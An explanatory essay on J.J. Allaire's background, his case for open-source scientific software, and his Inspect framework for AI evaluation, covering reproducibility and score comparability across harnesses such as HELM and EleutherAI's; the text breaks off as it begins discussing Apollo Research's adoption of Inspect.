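# J.J. Allaire's Case for Shared, Open-Source AI Evaluation Tools

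## Who is J.J. Allaire, and what did he build for testing AI models?

J.J. Allaire is an American software engineer and entrepreneur. He founded RStudio, now called Posit, which makes open-source software for statistics and data science. In 2024 he joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. At AISI, he created Inspect, an open-source program for running such tests. Allaire thinks organisations that test AI models should share tools instead of each building its own, much as he earlier favoured open tools for scientists.

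An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, ending in a score or a judged record. It could be a thousand chemistry questions with an answer key, or a sealed-off computer on which a model has to find a hidden file. A benchmark is a published evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, which people use to compare models. For instance, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and in SWE-Bench, the model has to fix faults that users reported in real software projects.

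A harness is the software that runs an evaluation. It sends tasks to the model, handles any tools the model uses, scores the answers and records the results. Much of this work is tedious and easy to get wrong. Companies that sell access to models cap the number of requests, connections drop, and a run that fails at question 900 should not have to start again at question 1. Husain (2025) explains in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, his notes on a talk by Allaire, that Inspect can retry failed runs automatically, keep the samples it has already finished and pick up where it stopped.

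Some groups write an in-house harness, purely for their own use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, had run tens of thousands of samples on a lightweight in-house system, according to its *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024). Inspect is a framework, a more general, reusable harness on which people can build many different evaluations. In *Intro to Inspect*, the slides for a June 2024 workshop, Allaire (2024) compared it to the harnesses embedded in benchmark suites, such as OpenAI's Evals and EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, and added that he had designed Inspect from the start for more complex tests.

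### One question, from dataset to score

An Inspect evaluation consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. A hypothetical evaluation might test whether a model can do timetable arithmetic.

The dataset is a table. The input column holds what the model will receive. The target column holds the right answer or guidance for grading, and is left out of the prompt. One row of the timetable dataset has the input "A train leaves Leeds at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" and the target "16:25".

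The solver determines how the model produces its answer. The simplest one passes the input to the model and collects the reply. The timetable evaluation first uses a template to wrap the question in an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a line that begins "ANSWER:". The model might then reply that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:50 is 15:50, and that 35 minutes more makes 16:25, and end with "ANSWER: 16:25".

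The scorer compares this output with the target. Here it extracts the text after "ANSWER:", finds that it matches the target, and marks the sample correct. Inspect repeats the process for every row and then aggregates the marks. If the model gets 164 of 200 questions right, the accuracy is 0.82. Whoever writes the evaluation can also request a standard error, here about 0.027, which indicates how much the accuracy might change with a different set of 200 similar questions.

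Small choices in these parts change the score. If the model had written "ANSWER: 4:25 pm", it would have been right, but a scorer that only matches text would have marked it wrong. If that happened on 12 of the 164 right answers, accuracy would drop to 0.76 even though the model's arithmetic was the same. One remedy is to have a language model judge whether the answer and the target agree. Allaire's slides include such a scorer for mathematics problems, where 2x+3 and 3+2x are the same answer written differently. A weakness of this method is that the model under test grades its own answers in a standard model-graded scorer unless the author picks another grader, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation.

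The solver matters just as much. An author can add a step in which the model criticises its first answer and tries again. In AISI's tutorial, the solver for an evaluation about capital cities lets the model ask for a hint. The questions and marking stay the same in both cases, but the score now measures how well the model does with a second chance or a clue.

The same three parts also cover tests that are unlike a quiz. In another of AISI's examples, a "capture the flag" exercise from computer security, each input describes a system with a secret string hidden in it. The solver is an agent, a loop in which the model reasons, runs a command, reads the result and repeats. It works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the model's code away from the host machine, and has up to three attempts at submitting an answer. The scorer simply checks whether the secret string appears in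 what the model submitted. Nearly all the difficulty is in the solver and the sandbox, so a home-made harness for this sort of test takes a lot of work to build.

Inspect writes a log of each run. According to Allaire's slides, the log holds each sample's input, output, target and score, along with the solver steps, model settings, token usage and any errors. A viewer lets a researcher open a single sample and read the whole exchange, which would reveal the "4:25 pm" problem in the timetable test. If the evaluation's code is in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of software, the log also identifies the exact version. Allaire said his aim was to let someone reproduce an evaluation with only its log file as context.

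Allaire noted in the slides that he had borrowed the solver from OpenAI's Evals and made it more general. The emphasis on rerunning work from a complete record resembles his earlier work on documents that contain their own code.

### From ColdFusion to the AI Security Institute

Allaire's first companies sold proprietary software, keeping the source code closed. In 1995 he created ColdFusion, a language and server for building web applications, and founded Allaire Corporation to sell it. The company went public in 1999, and Macromedia bought it in 2001. His next company, Onfolio, made tools for collecting research from the web. Microsoft acquired it in 2006, and at Microsoft he created Windows Live Writer, a program for writing blog posts. After Microsoft discontinued the program, other developers continued it as an open-source project called Open Live Writer.

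Allaire founded RStudio in 2009, and its first product was an open-source editor for R, a programming language that statisticians use. From 2013 he worked on R Markdown, a family of packages that let researchers write a report's text and the code for its analysis in one file. He and Charles Teague created its successor, Quarto, which does the same for several programming languages, including Python. The company announced Quarto in July 2022. RStudio changed its name to Posit that year, and it lists reproducible research as one of the purposes of its open-source work.

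Allaire signs the opening message of Posit's *2026 Annual Report* as founder and executive chair, and Tareef Kawaf signs as president and chief executive. Some biographies are out of date and still describe Allaire as chief executive.

Allaire was a staff engineer at AISI and led the development of Inspect, according to the biographical note in *Case study* (Allaire, 2024), a piece for OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology. Husain describes the period as a sabbatical, which would fit with his keeping a senior role at Posit. Allaire had no long record in AI safety when he arrived, but he had built tools that other people use for technical work. That experience shows in Inspect's features, including its log viewer and its extension for a popular code editor.

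Allaire has stayed involved since the first release. AISI now lists itself and Meridian Labs as Inspect's developers. IT Brief New Zealand describes Meridian as a nonprofit focused on AI evaluation that also hosts Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts of AI agents. Allaire's account on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages, lists Inspect, Scout, a dozen related packages and one for Quarto. An account listing shows who can publish a package but not who writes the code, so it is fair evidence that he is still involved and weak evidence of how much.

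### Inspect and Inspect Evals

AISI released Inspect as open source in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code with very few conditions. AISI's two-line notice, *Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect*, lists help with writing prompts, tool use, multi-turn conversations and grading by models as features. Inspect now connects to more than 20 providers of AI models, and it can run and test outside agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

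Inspect Evals followed six months later, in November 2024. It is a separate public collection of ready-made evaluations that run on the Inspect framework. Inspect alone is enough for writing a new test, such as one of timetable arithmetic, but someone who wants to know how a model does on SWE-Bench can take the finished version from Inspect Evals and run it with one command. Without the collection, its maintainers write in *Inspect Evals*, a page on the charitable funding site Manifund, people would have to use unmaintained research code from each benchmark's own repository.

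In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire presented the collection as joint work with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. It launched with dozens of evaluations in areas such as coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and general knowledge, including most of the benchmarks that AI companies commonly report for their own models. By November 2026, AISI counted over 200 evaluations.

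Different people run the two projects. Jay, head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, acknowledged on an online forum that the structure "is pretty confusing". At that time, Arcadia Impact maintained the collection under a contract with AISI. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating the risks of advanced AI, now maintains it, according to the nonprofit's *Inspect Evals* package page of November 2026. The split matters for judging Allaire's work because a fault in one benchmark may have nothing to do with the framework he designed. A well-designed framework also does not guarantee that a volunteer has copied a benchmark into it faithfully.

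### The record of his views on evaluation

Allaire has written little, and only briefly, about how the field should test AI models. The best single source is his announcement of Inspect Evals, published on AISI's website under his name and the job title "Technical Staff". In it he complains that organisations had kept their benchmark code "siloed", and that one result was duplicated work. But the announcement is a launch notice on a government website, written as "we" throughout, and people rarely use launch notices to air doubts about a product. It is good evidence of why he favoured sharing, but not of any reservations he had.

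Allaire's workshop slides from June 2024 are also his own work, though less official. He is their only named author, and he put the source files online with the code for the examples. The slides consist of bullet points and code, mostly about design, and they include phrases such as "bridging research and production" without whatever he said aloud to explain them. Husain, who hosted the conference, lists the talk under 6 July 2024 in *Evals*, but *JJ Allaire's Inspect Framework for LLM Evals* (Wu, 2024) shows that an attendee had already posted about it on 20 June. The July date is probably the day the listing went up.

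Allaire gave a second talk, a guest lecture for Husain's course, in mid-2025. It is known mainly through the notes Husain published on 23 June, which go through the lecture slide by slide with timestamps. Many of the slides match those of 2024, so Husain's account of the design is easy to check, and it is accurate. His account of the motivation is harder to rely on, because his statement that Allaire built Inspect to make evaluations more reproducible is a paraphrase. The notes are also imprecise in places. They list "Grok" among the AI laboratories that use Inspect, but Grok is a model made by xAI. The few direct quotations deal with minor points, such as Allaire's remark that he does not want to "steer people" towards using Inspect's tools for purposes other than evaluation.

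The OpenUK case study is the longest statement under Allaire's name, but it sounds the least like him. It refers to "the Institute" in the third person, calls Inspect "groundbreaking" and describes AISI as a "thought leader in AI safety". Allaire or a press office may have drafted it. It is safest to read its arguments about trust and collaboration as AISI's case for the project, which he was willing to sign. Inspect's documentation is also an institutional text. Its recommended citation lists AISI as the author, so a design choice explained there may be Allaire's or a colleague's.

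## Why did he argue that scientific software should be open source?

In the early 1990s, Allaire was a graduate student in political science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he worked on a study of how well the state's new school voucher programme worked. The programme paid for some low-income children in Milwaukee to attend private schools. A group at Harvard, convinced that the Madison team's conclusions would be wrong, asked for the data. The team had it in Paradox, a database program, and could easily have sent the files, which would have saved the Harvard researchers from typing everything in again. Instead, "we printed out all the data and shipped them crates of paper", Allaire recalled in a 2020 talk, according to Posit's transcript.

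The detail about the crates comes from his recollection, but the dispute is documented. Viadero (1998), in *Researcher at Center of Storm Over Vouchers*, reports that John Witte, who conducted the Madison study, did not share the data at once and cited state restrictions and privacy. Witte had found that voucher pupils did no better on tests than pupils in public schools. When the Harvard group analysed the data in 1995, it found that voucher pupils did better after three and four years. The Princeton economist Rouse (1998), in *Schools and Student Achievement*, then found gains in mathematics but none in reading. She traced the disagreement to the teams' samples and to how each had adjusted for differences between pupils. Researchers outside Madison needed the shared data to find out why the results differed, though it did not settle whether vouchers improved test scores.

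The story, which Allaire introduced as an aside, does not quite work as an argument for open-source software. Harvard lacked data that the team already had in a convenient format, so a free licence for Paradox would have changed nothing.

Allaire's keynote at RStudio's conference in January 2020 was mainly about software. His slides, *Free and Open Source Software for Data Science* (Allaire, 2020), begin with his years of making proprietary tools at startups, which he describes as "built to be sold (where typically sold ≈ destroyed)". By 2008 he wanted to make tools that would last and that people could use whatever their means. This led him to open source, and most of his arguments about science came later, as he got to know R users. In an interview for Posit's *Data science hangout*, he similarly said that he had found it disappointing that a product's fate depended on its company's, and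 that he saw price as an obstacle to adoption.

### What "free" means

Allaire distinguishes software that costs nothing from software that comes without restrictions, and he thinks the second property matters more for science. He relies on four freedoms from the Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?*, and a program counts as free only if its users have all of them:

- to run the program as they wish, for any purpose
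- to study how it works and change it, which requires access to the source code
- to redistribute copies
- to distribute their own modified versions, which also requires the source code

Under the definition, a company may charge for free software but may not later revoke the freedoms of a user who has done nothing wrong. The foundation regards "open source" as a different philosophy but accepts that nearly all open-source programs meet its definition of free software. Allaire uses the two terms together.

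### Four reasons

Reproducibility means that someone else, or the same team later, can rerun a piece of work and check its result. "The baseline requirement for reproducibility is that I can run your software!" Allaire wrote. If an economist publishes an estimate made with a proprietary statistics package, a colleague who wants to check it must at least buy a licence. If the vendor has gone out of business or withdrawn the old version, even the economist cannot rerun the work. In 2020 Allaire concluded that only free and open-source software assures reproducibility in the long term. He was more careful in a second keynote in 2022, which he gave with Hadley Wickham, the company's chief scientist. He said then that open source "kind of ensures, or at least creates the conditions for" reproducibility, according to Posit's transcript.

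His second reason is resilience. Products and companies disappear, and he did not want research to depend on the survival of either. Sometimes the software survives, but the vendor raises the price sharply because it knows that customers now depend on it. The four freedoms guard against both problems by letting users fork a project, which means taking its code and continuing it independently of its original owner. Allaire's example is MySQL, an open-source database. Sun bought MySQL, and Oracle, which sells a proprietary database, then bought Sun. In Allaire's telling, Oracle was preparing to exploit its position, so the community forked the code and continued it as MariaDB.

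According to Datamation, Michael Widenius, who created MySQL, had in fact already left Sun to work on MariaDB before Oracle announced the purchase in April 2009. He said in Computerworld's *Dead database walking* that the fork succeeded only because some people were willing to spend a lot of money without much hope of getting it back. "Open source doesn't guarantee that a project can be forked and saved," he said. Although he had taken many of MySQL's developers with him, it still took three years to attract paying customers on a larger scale. The licence permitted the fork, but it also needed engineers and money, which the users of a small scientific package with one maintainer may not have.

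Allaire's third reason, participation, concerns who decides which methods scientists can use. He thought a single vendor was "fundamentally incapable" of keeping up with the methods scientists invent. In R, a statistician with a new technique can publish it as a package on CRAN, the public archive of R packages, and others can install it for free. This supports what Allaire called a "long tail" of tools, some for very small groups of specialists. A company that has to recover its costs would have little reason to build many of these.

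This openness can work against reproducibility. Each package has its own developers, who may change or abandon it, and scripts that depend on it may then stop working. *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers*, a study of ecology research, found that the code for an average paper depended on 66 packages. All the code ran for only 36 of 133 papers, and for 17 papers the reasons for failure included deprecated packages. However, papers that used more packages were no less likely to have working code, so using many packages may not itself be the problem.

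Finally, Allaire wanted the tools to be accessible to everyone. He compared this to public education, arguing that a democracy is better off if everyone has the basic tools of inquiry, regardless of their means. Proprietary companies can provide some of this access too. Wolfram Research, which makes the proprietary mathematics program Mathematica, offers free cloud accounts with limits on memory and computing time, and a free version for the cheap Raspberry Pi computer. Many students also have access through their universities, as Wolfram (2021) points out in *Six Reasons Why the Wolfram Language Is (Like) Open Source*. But Wolfram decides who qualifies and can change the terms, while no company can take away or restrict a version of R that people already have.

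### The objection from Wolfram

Allaire did not think open source had solved the problem of building scientific software. He worried that many projects lacked money and cohesion, and he said over half of software engineering is "solving boring problems". The objection he took most seriously was Jon McLoone's case for Wolfram in *Why Wolfram Tech Isn't Open Source* (2019). Allaire put McLoone's twelve reasons on the screen and said he generally agreed with the analysis.

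McLoone accepts that open source works well when small, independent groups can each work on part of a problem. But Wolfram aims to build a single language in which statistics, geometry, image processing and other fields share the same syntax and data types, and he argues that this requires central control of the design. He also thinks that volunteers prefer building new features to testing, writing documentation and keeping old code working. Grants run for fixed periods, so they favour a first release over long-term support. Forks can split users between competing versions. A company with steady income from customers can pay people to test, document and maintain its software for decades.

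Allaire reduced this to three requirements: strong technical leadership, a group that works together towards shared goals, and a "financial engine" that can pay talented people for many years. He agreed with all three but thought an open-source company could meet them, and he offered RStudio as proof.

That is a good answer to the points about organisation and money, but a weaker one to McLoone's point about design. CRAN is a huge collection of packages by people who mostly did not coordinate, which Allaire sees as its great strength and McLoone would see as a defect. Someone who wants one consistent language with everything included still has a reason to prefer Wolfram's. RStudio's tidyverse, a family of data analysis packages that share a design, shows that an open-source company can also do some central design, though Allaire did not make that argument in the talk.

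When a reader raised reproducibility in the comments under his post, McLoone replied that clear documentation matters more than visible source code, because it lets someone else obtain the same answer with different software. He added that hardly any users read the source of the languages they use. His argument about documentation is fair for a definite integral, which any competent program should compute, but it is weaker when two programs disagree and someone has to find out why. Another commenter complained that a user who selects a named method in Mathematica cannot be sure it is the standard algorithm rather than a subtly altered one.

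### Who pays, and why trust them?

RStudio began with a few people working only on open-source software. Around 2013, they decided to build a business that could pay for more of it. Allaire describes the result as a "virtuous cycle". The free tools attract many users. Some of them work in large organisations, which need help with security, scale and deployment. RStudio sells products that meet those needs and spends part of the revenue on the free tools.

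The model depends on which products are free and which are paid. Allaire's rule is that packages, file formats and core productivity tools should be open source, so that nobody's work is locked into one vendor's products. The company charges for online services and for tools that run R in large, complex environments. If a bank stopped paying RStudio, its analysts would lose some convenience, but their code and reports would still run.

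McLoone had argued in his post that a company that gives away the core software and charges for extras has a motive to withhold features customers will need later, such as security. RStudio's paid products fit that description fairly well. Allaire's rule protects customers from being trapped, but the company could still be tempted to change which features are free.

In the keynote, Allaire called corporations "inherently sketchy" as stewards of scientific software, and in the slides he described them as "by-default not trustworthy" because they maximise profit. In *RStudio, PBC* (Allaire, 2020), the announcement that went with the talk, he told users to be wary of software companies' motives, especially when those companies make tools essential to their work. He blamed the law more than the people in charge. American courts have generally held that directors must put shareholders first. In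 1919, for example, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against Ford after it had stopped paying dividends to cut prices and raise wages.

His remedy was to turn RStudio into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. RStudio's stated benefit is making free, open-source tools for scientific research, data science and technical communication. Allaire and Wickham (2022), in *RStudio is becoming Posit*, date the change to 2019, at most a few months before the keynote. Allaire also said the company would never be for sale. He had personally held the right to block a sale, and he passed it to a group inside the company so that the right would outlast him.

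The software licences let users keep and develop code that the company has already released, whatever happens to the company, but they don't require anyone to write the next version. The charter addresses that gap only by requiring directors to balance interests, which leaves them a good deal of discretion.

Allaire cited staffing as a sign of RStudio's commitment to open source. In 2020, the company had 36 full-time engineers on open-source software, 54% of its engineering resources. In 2022 it had 43, or about 40% of its engineers, and he hoped for 143 within five years. Those percentages imply that the rest of the engineering staff roughly doubled, from about 31 to about 65, while the open-source group grew by seven. The commercial side can therefore grow much faster than the open-source work it is supposed to fund, though this doesn't show that the company changed where it drew the line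 between open-source and commercial software. Allaire also said that dozens of other employees contributed to open source.

### Running the code and getting the same result

Allaire is right that nobody can rerun an analysis without working software, but a licence to run a program does not ensure that it will work. The Free Software Foundation says that its first freedom, the freedom to run a program, means that nobody may stop users from running it and has nothing to do with whether the program works in a given environment.

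R is free, but research code written in it often fails to run. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) ran R files from more than 2,000 public research datasets in a clean environment, and 74% failed on the first attempt. After automatic repairs to file paths and missing packages, more than half still failed.

Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, did more to help the code run. They worked out which packages each project needed and built an environment to match. Only 26% of 460 scripts ran. Missing packages were the most common cause of failure, followed by file paths that did not work on another machine. Of the 264 projects, 98.8% had no file listing the software they depended on. AI coding agents have made some of these faults easier to fix. Alizadeh, Mosleh and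 colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, report that Claude Code fixed missing packages and file paths in research code already known to be reproducible.

Code that runs may still give different results. Trisovic and colleagues took three of the datasets whose files had all run and compared the output with the original results. In one, some decimal digits had changed, possibly because a package was no longer available. They describe successful execution as necessary but not sufficient for reproducibility. They also found that code from the journals with the strictest sharing rules ran most often, so journal policies may matter as well as researchers' choice of software.

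These studies of R did not compare it with proprietary software, so they don't show that proprietary software does better. The choice of R by Trisovic and colleagues also gives Allaire some support. R and Stata, a proprietary statistics program, were the two most popular languages in the archive they used, and they chose R partly because of its open-source licence. They could install three versions of it on rented cloud machines and test thousands of other people's scripts, but they did not test the Stata code.

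## Why does he want AI evaluators to share the same tools?

When he announced Inspect Evals in November 2024, Allaire wrote that each organisation kept its benchmark code to itself, which led to duplicated work, "lack of peer review", and fewer evaluations than everyone would like. To run SWE-Bench, for example, a team has to set up sandboxes, connect the model to its tools and get the scoring code working, so five organisations working separately do the same work five times. Allaire wrote that benchmarks for agents had been slow and complicated to set up. This also helps explain the shortage of evaluations, since a small group may skip a test it lacks the resources to build.

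His point about peer review is that people outside an organisation can't catch mistakes in code that only insiders read. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a project to move existing benchmarks onto one common harness, gives examples of the problems that outsiders can find. The project's developers routinely found reference solutions that failed a benchmark's own tests, scoring scripts with undocumented randomness, and leaderboard scores from code that differed from the public release. Those benchmarks had released at least some of their code, and private ones are unlikely to have fewer problems.

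Allaire has never explained in one place why he wants evaluators to share tools. Two of his reasons, peer review and common standards, come from the announcement. Reproducibility comes mainly from Husain's notes, and transparency comes from the OpenUK case study.

### Rerunning an evaluation

According to Husain, Allaire built Inspect to make evaluations more reproducible, especially large evaluations of the most advanced models. A single command runs a benchmark, so a second team doesn't have to guess how the first one put its code together. The logs also have a fixed structure that other programs can read. If one team gets 78% and another gets 71%, they can compare their logs sample by sample to find where the results differ.

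But reproducing an evaluation also requires the same model, and many of the most important models are available only as companies' online services. Such models change over time, as Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* points out, so the same test may give a different score a few months later. The company can also withdraw the model. Allaire's baseline for reproducibility is being able to run the other person's software, and a proprietary model fails it because nobody outside the company can keep a copy. If a second proprietary model grades the answers, that model can also change or be withdrawn.

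The problem is much smaller for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Inspect can run these on a researcher's own machines, so the researcher can archive the model along with the code. For a proprietary model, the log is still useful. Someone who discovers that a scorer wrongly rejected "4:25 pm" can mark the saved answers again even if the model no longer exists, though this doesn't repeat the test itself.

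Even an unchanged model may not give the same answers twice. In the code that Allaire published with his 2024 workshop slides, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, runs four times by default, with a setting that adds some randomness to the model's choice of words. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents organise scattered information, reports three runs of one model with identical settings. The overall scores differed by at most 0.4 points, but scores on individual tasks differed by 5.9 points on average between two runs. A rerun can therefore confirm an average quite well, but it can't be expected to reproduce each answer.

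### What outsiders can see

In the OpenUK case study, Allaire argues that open code lets independent researchers check AISI's methods and results, which helps persuade sceptical policymakers. Reading the code does reveal problems that can't be seen in a score. *Rollout Cards* (2026) compares public implementations of several benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, the code shortens prompts that are too long for the model and logs each sample as a complete result. The output doesn't include a count of shortened prompts, so a reader of the final score could not know that the model had seen only part of some questions.

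Inspect also makes it easy to publish the evidence behind a score. One command turns a set of logs into a website that needs no special server, so a researcher can host it for free on a service such as GitHub Pages. Visitors can then decide whether they agree with each mark.

Nothing obliges an organisation to do this. The MIT licence lets a company run Inspect in private, rewrite the scorer and publish a single percentage, in which case outsiders learn little more than the name of the software. UK AISI holds some things back too. In *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a June 2026 post about its wider evaluation software, it offers to open-source its methods and infrastructure "where we can". There can be good reasons for secrecy. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models, and a detailed test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon could itself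 be dangerous. Allaire's case for open tools is sound within its limits, but the tools only make it easier to publish results, and each organisation still decides whether to do so.

### Comparing scores

Two scores are comparable if they come from procedures similar enough for the difference between them to be evidence about the models. Allaire's announcement lists the "lack of shared standards of measurement" among the field's problems and describes Inspect Evals as a first step towards solving them. AISI's Playbook post explicitly makes comparability across providers a design aim.

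Inspect has a single interface to many companies' models, so an author can write a test once and switch models by changing a name in the command. Authors can also distribute solvers and scorers as ordinary Python packages, so two laboratories can install the same version of a scorer instead of each writing one from a description in a paper.

A dispute from 2023 shows why this matters. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a public leaderboard on which Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU than they had in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the software. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the code of the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Hugging Face ran both, along with a third version from HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, on the same questions:

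| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B in the first two columns and loses to it in the third. The prompts differed slightly, but what counted as an answer differed more. The original code compared only the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. HELM required the model to generate the letter, so a model whose most probable next word was "Zygote" got no credit, even if it gave the right letter a higher probability than the other three. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

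EleutherAI's contributors later changed their version to match the original. The episode partly supports Allaire's case. Hugging Face could find the cause only because all three implementations were public, and a single correction then reached everyone who updated the harness. But HELM and EleutherAI's harness were already shared, open-source tools, and having several such tools had given "MMLU score" several meanings.

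Inspect has since joined them. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested one small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in all three frameworks with nominally the same settings. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it scored 46.0% in EleutherAI's harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect. As before, the gaps arise partly because the frameworks score answers differently. On TruthfulQA, Inspect compared the probabilities of lettered options, while EleutherAI's harness compared those of the answers themselves. Each framework also drew its own 300 questions, and the version of Inspect tested dates from August 2024, so these numbers are a poor guide to how much the frameworks differ today. *SafetyRepro* does not estimate how much each cause contributes.

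I think the comparison supports using a common implementation, but it also suggests that open code alone doesn't provide one. If half the field uses Inspect and the other half uses HELM, each half can compare its own scores, but a reader comparing scores across the two is no better off than in 2023.

### The same framework with different settings

Even if every laboratory used Inspect, two of them could truthfully report running the same benchmark and still have tested different things, because they would have many settings to choose. Allaire's workshop version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows the model ten worked examples by default, but a user can ask for five or none. Users can also turn step-by-step reasoning on or off in his versions of MMLU and GPQA, where it is off by default for MMLU and on for GPQA.

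Tests of agents involve more choices. The capture-the-flag example in the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial gives the model two tools, three attempts and at most 30 messages. A test's author can also limit time, money and tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A laboratory that allowed ten attempts would very likely report a higher score than one that allowed three.

Li and colleagues measured how much such choices can matter within a single harness. They took three small open-weight models and varied the prompt, the number of examples, the randomness of the answers and the scoring method, which gave 48 combinations for most benchmarks. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, each of the six possible rankings of the models appeared under at least one combination. On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 combinations reversed the majority result on which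 of two models was better. Some reversals came from switching between two scoring methods that measure different things, but the result also flipped when the scoring method stayed the same. In a narrower check with larger models from two of the same families, the spread of scores almost vanished on XSTest but grew on TruthfulQA.

An agent's score can depend heavily on the program around the model, which manages its tools and decides when to stop. In Inspect, this program is part of the solver. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, with a standard agent program and 55.4% with Claude Code. The effect was smaller on InfoOrgBench, where changing the agent program moved the average score by less than a point, while the models' averages spanned 27 points. Claude Haiku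 4.5's score still varied by 5.3 points. An evaluator can't tell beforehand how much the agent program will matter on a given benchmark.

Giving every model identical settings can also be unfair. UK AISI found in *Optimal stopping* (2026) that fixed budgets systematically underestimate agents, especially newer ones. A million-token limit might be ample for a model that gives up early but cut off another that is still making progress. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, makes the related point that a standardised setting is the evaluator's choice, and not necessarily the one correct reading of the benchmark.

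People still have to agree on settings, and a framework can only make an agreement easy to follow and departures from it easy to see. Some of that work is happening elsewhere. A network of government institutes from ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an automatic warning whenever two organisations' scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5% of the scale. If both organisations shared their Inspect logs, the logs would help someone who received such a warning find the setting responsible.

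### Governments and laboratories on common ground

Allaire stated his purpose most clearly in AISI's June 2026 Playbook post, where he said he wanted "a strong technical foundation for governments, researchers, and labs to collaborate" on testing advanced models. The 2024 case study describes the purpose in almost the same terms, so he did not invent it after other organisations had adopted Inspect. The earlier account is useful evidence because the 2026 post was promotional and came two years after Inspect's release, when Allaire was a founder at Meridian Labs and might naturally have tidied up the story.

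A common format makes it easier for organisations to use each other's work. A government institute that finds a worrying behaviour could send the developer its evaluation and log, and the developer could run the same test on the next version of the model without translating it into an in-house harness. Others can also improve the framework. Allaire promised the audience of his 2025 lecture that if they put effort into a contribution, Inspect's developers would work with them to get it accepted. Apollo Research's first argument for moving to an open-source framework was that it would avoid duplicated effort.

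Some duplication is useful, though. People noticed the MMLU discrepancy because Meta and Hugging Face had used different code. If both had used EleutherAI's harness, their numbers would have agreed and nobody would have had much reason to examine the code. A fault in a shared scorer gives everyone the same wrong answer, including the government institutes that are supposed to check the companies' claims.

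Allaire's best reply is peer review, since one implementation that many people examine may well be more reliable than five that nobody examines. But that depends on people examining the code, and McLoone's remark that hardly any users read the source of their programming languages probably applies to evaluation frameworks too. Even if everyone used Inspect for routine work, I would want an occasional independent implementation for important results.

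### What carried over from scientific software

Much of this resembles what Allaire used to say about R, but he doesn't draw the connection in the announcement, the case study or the 2026 statement. The case study's biographical note mentions RStudio and Quarto only as earlier projects, so the connection is an inference from his similar arguments.

Reproducibility is the clearest link between Inspect and Allaire's earlier work on data science software. In the abstract of his keynote, *Open Source Software for Data Science*, Allaire (2020) called for a "reliable and trustworthy foundation for reproducible research". Inspect's published logs, like R Markdown and Quarto documents, can give readers a result together with the material needed to check it. Participation is another link, since anyone can write a package that extends Inspect, just as a statistician can add a method to R. Trust matters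 in both, but in 2020 Allaire worried about whether scientists could trust the companies that made their tools, whereas the case study is about whether policymakers can trust the tests.

Allaire's concern with comparability between institutions is new. He had little reason to want everyone to use R, because two economists who fit the same model in R and Stata should get the same estimate. A benchmark score depends much more on the procedure. His concern with comparability is also in tension with his enthusiasm for a "long tail" of tools. A scientist gains more choice from having several R packages for related techniques, but different implementations of MMLU can give the same model different scores. On this point Allaire has moved some way towards McLoone's case for central control. Inspect is a compromise, with a common core that outsiders can extend.

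His concern about price has faded. RStudio's *A Message from our CEO* promised essential tools to everyone "regardless of economic means", while the case study mentions only lower barriers to entry. A free licence also covers less of the cost in this field, because tokens still have to be paid for. Some evaluations of advanced models now need hundreds of millions of them, according to AISI's post on optimal stopping.

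In his statements on evaluation, Allaire also doesn't repeat his old warnings about corporate owners or mention the value of being able to fork a project. He doesn't explain who will maintain the tools in the long run, though that question used to concern him a great deal. In *RStudio 2022 and beyond*, Allaire and Wickham (2022) observed that companies such as Wolfram and MathWorks employ hundreds of people on scientific software, and thought that open source probably needed something similar. A government paid for the initial work on Inspect, and governments can also change their priorities.

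## What happened when organisations adopted the shared tools?

Apollo Research's move to Inspect is the best-documented case, because Apollo explained its doubts as well as its reasons in a blog post. The undated post appears to date from late 2024, about half a year after Inspect became public. It refers to AISI by the name the institute dropped in February 2025, and it sits next to Apollo's 18-month update on the blog.

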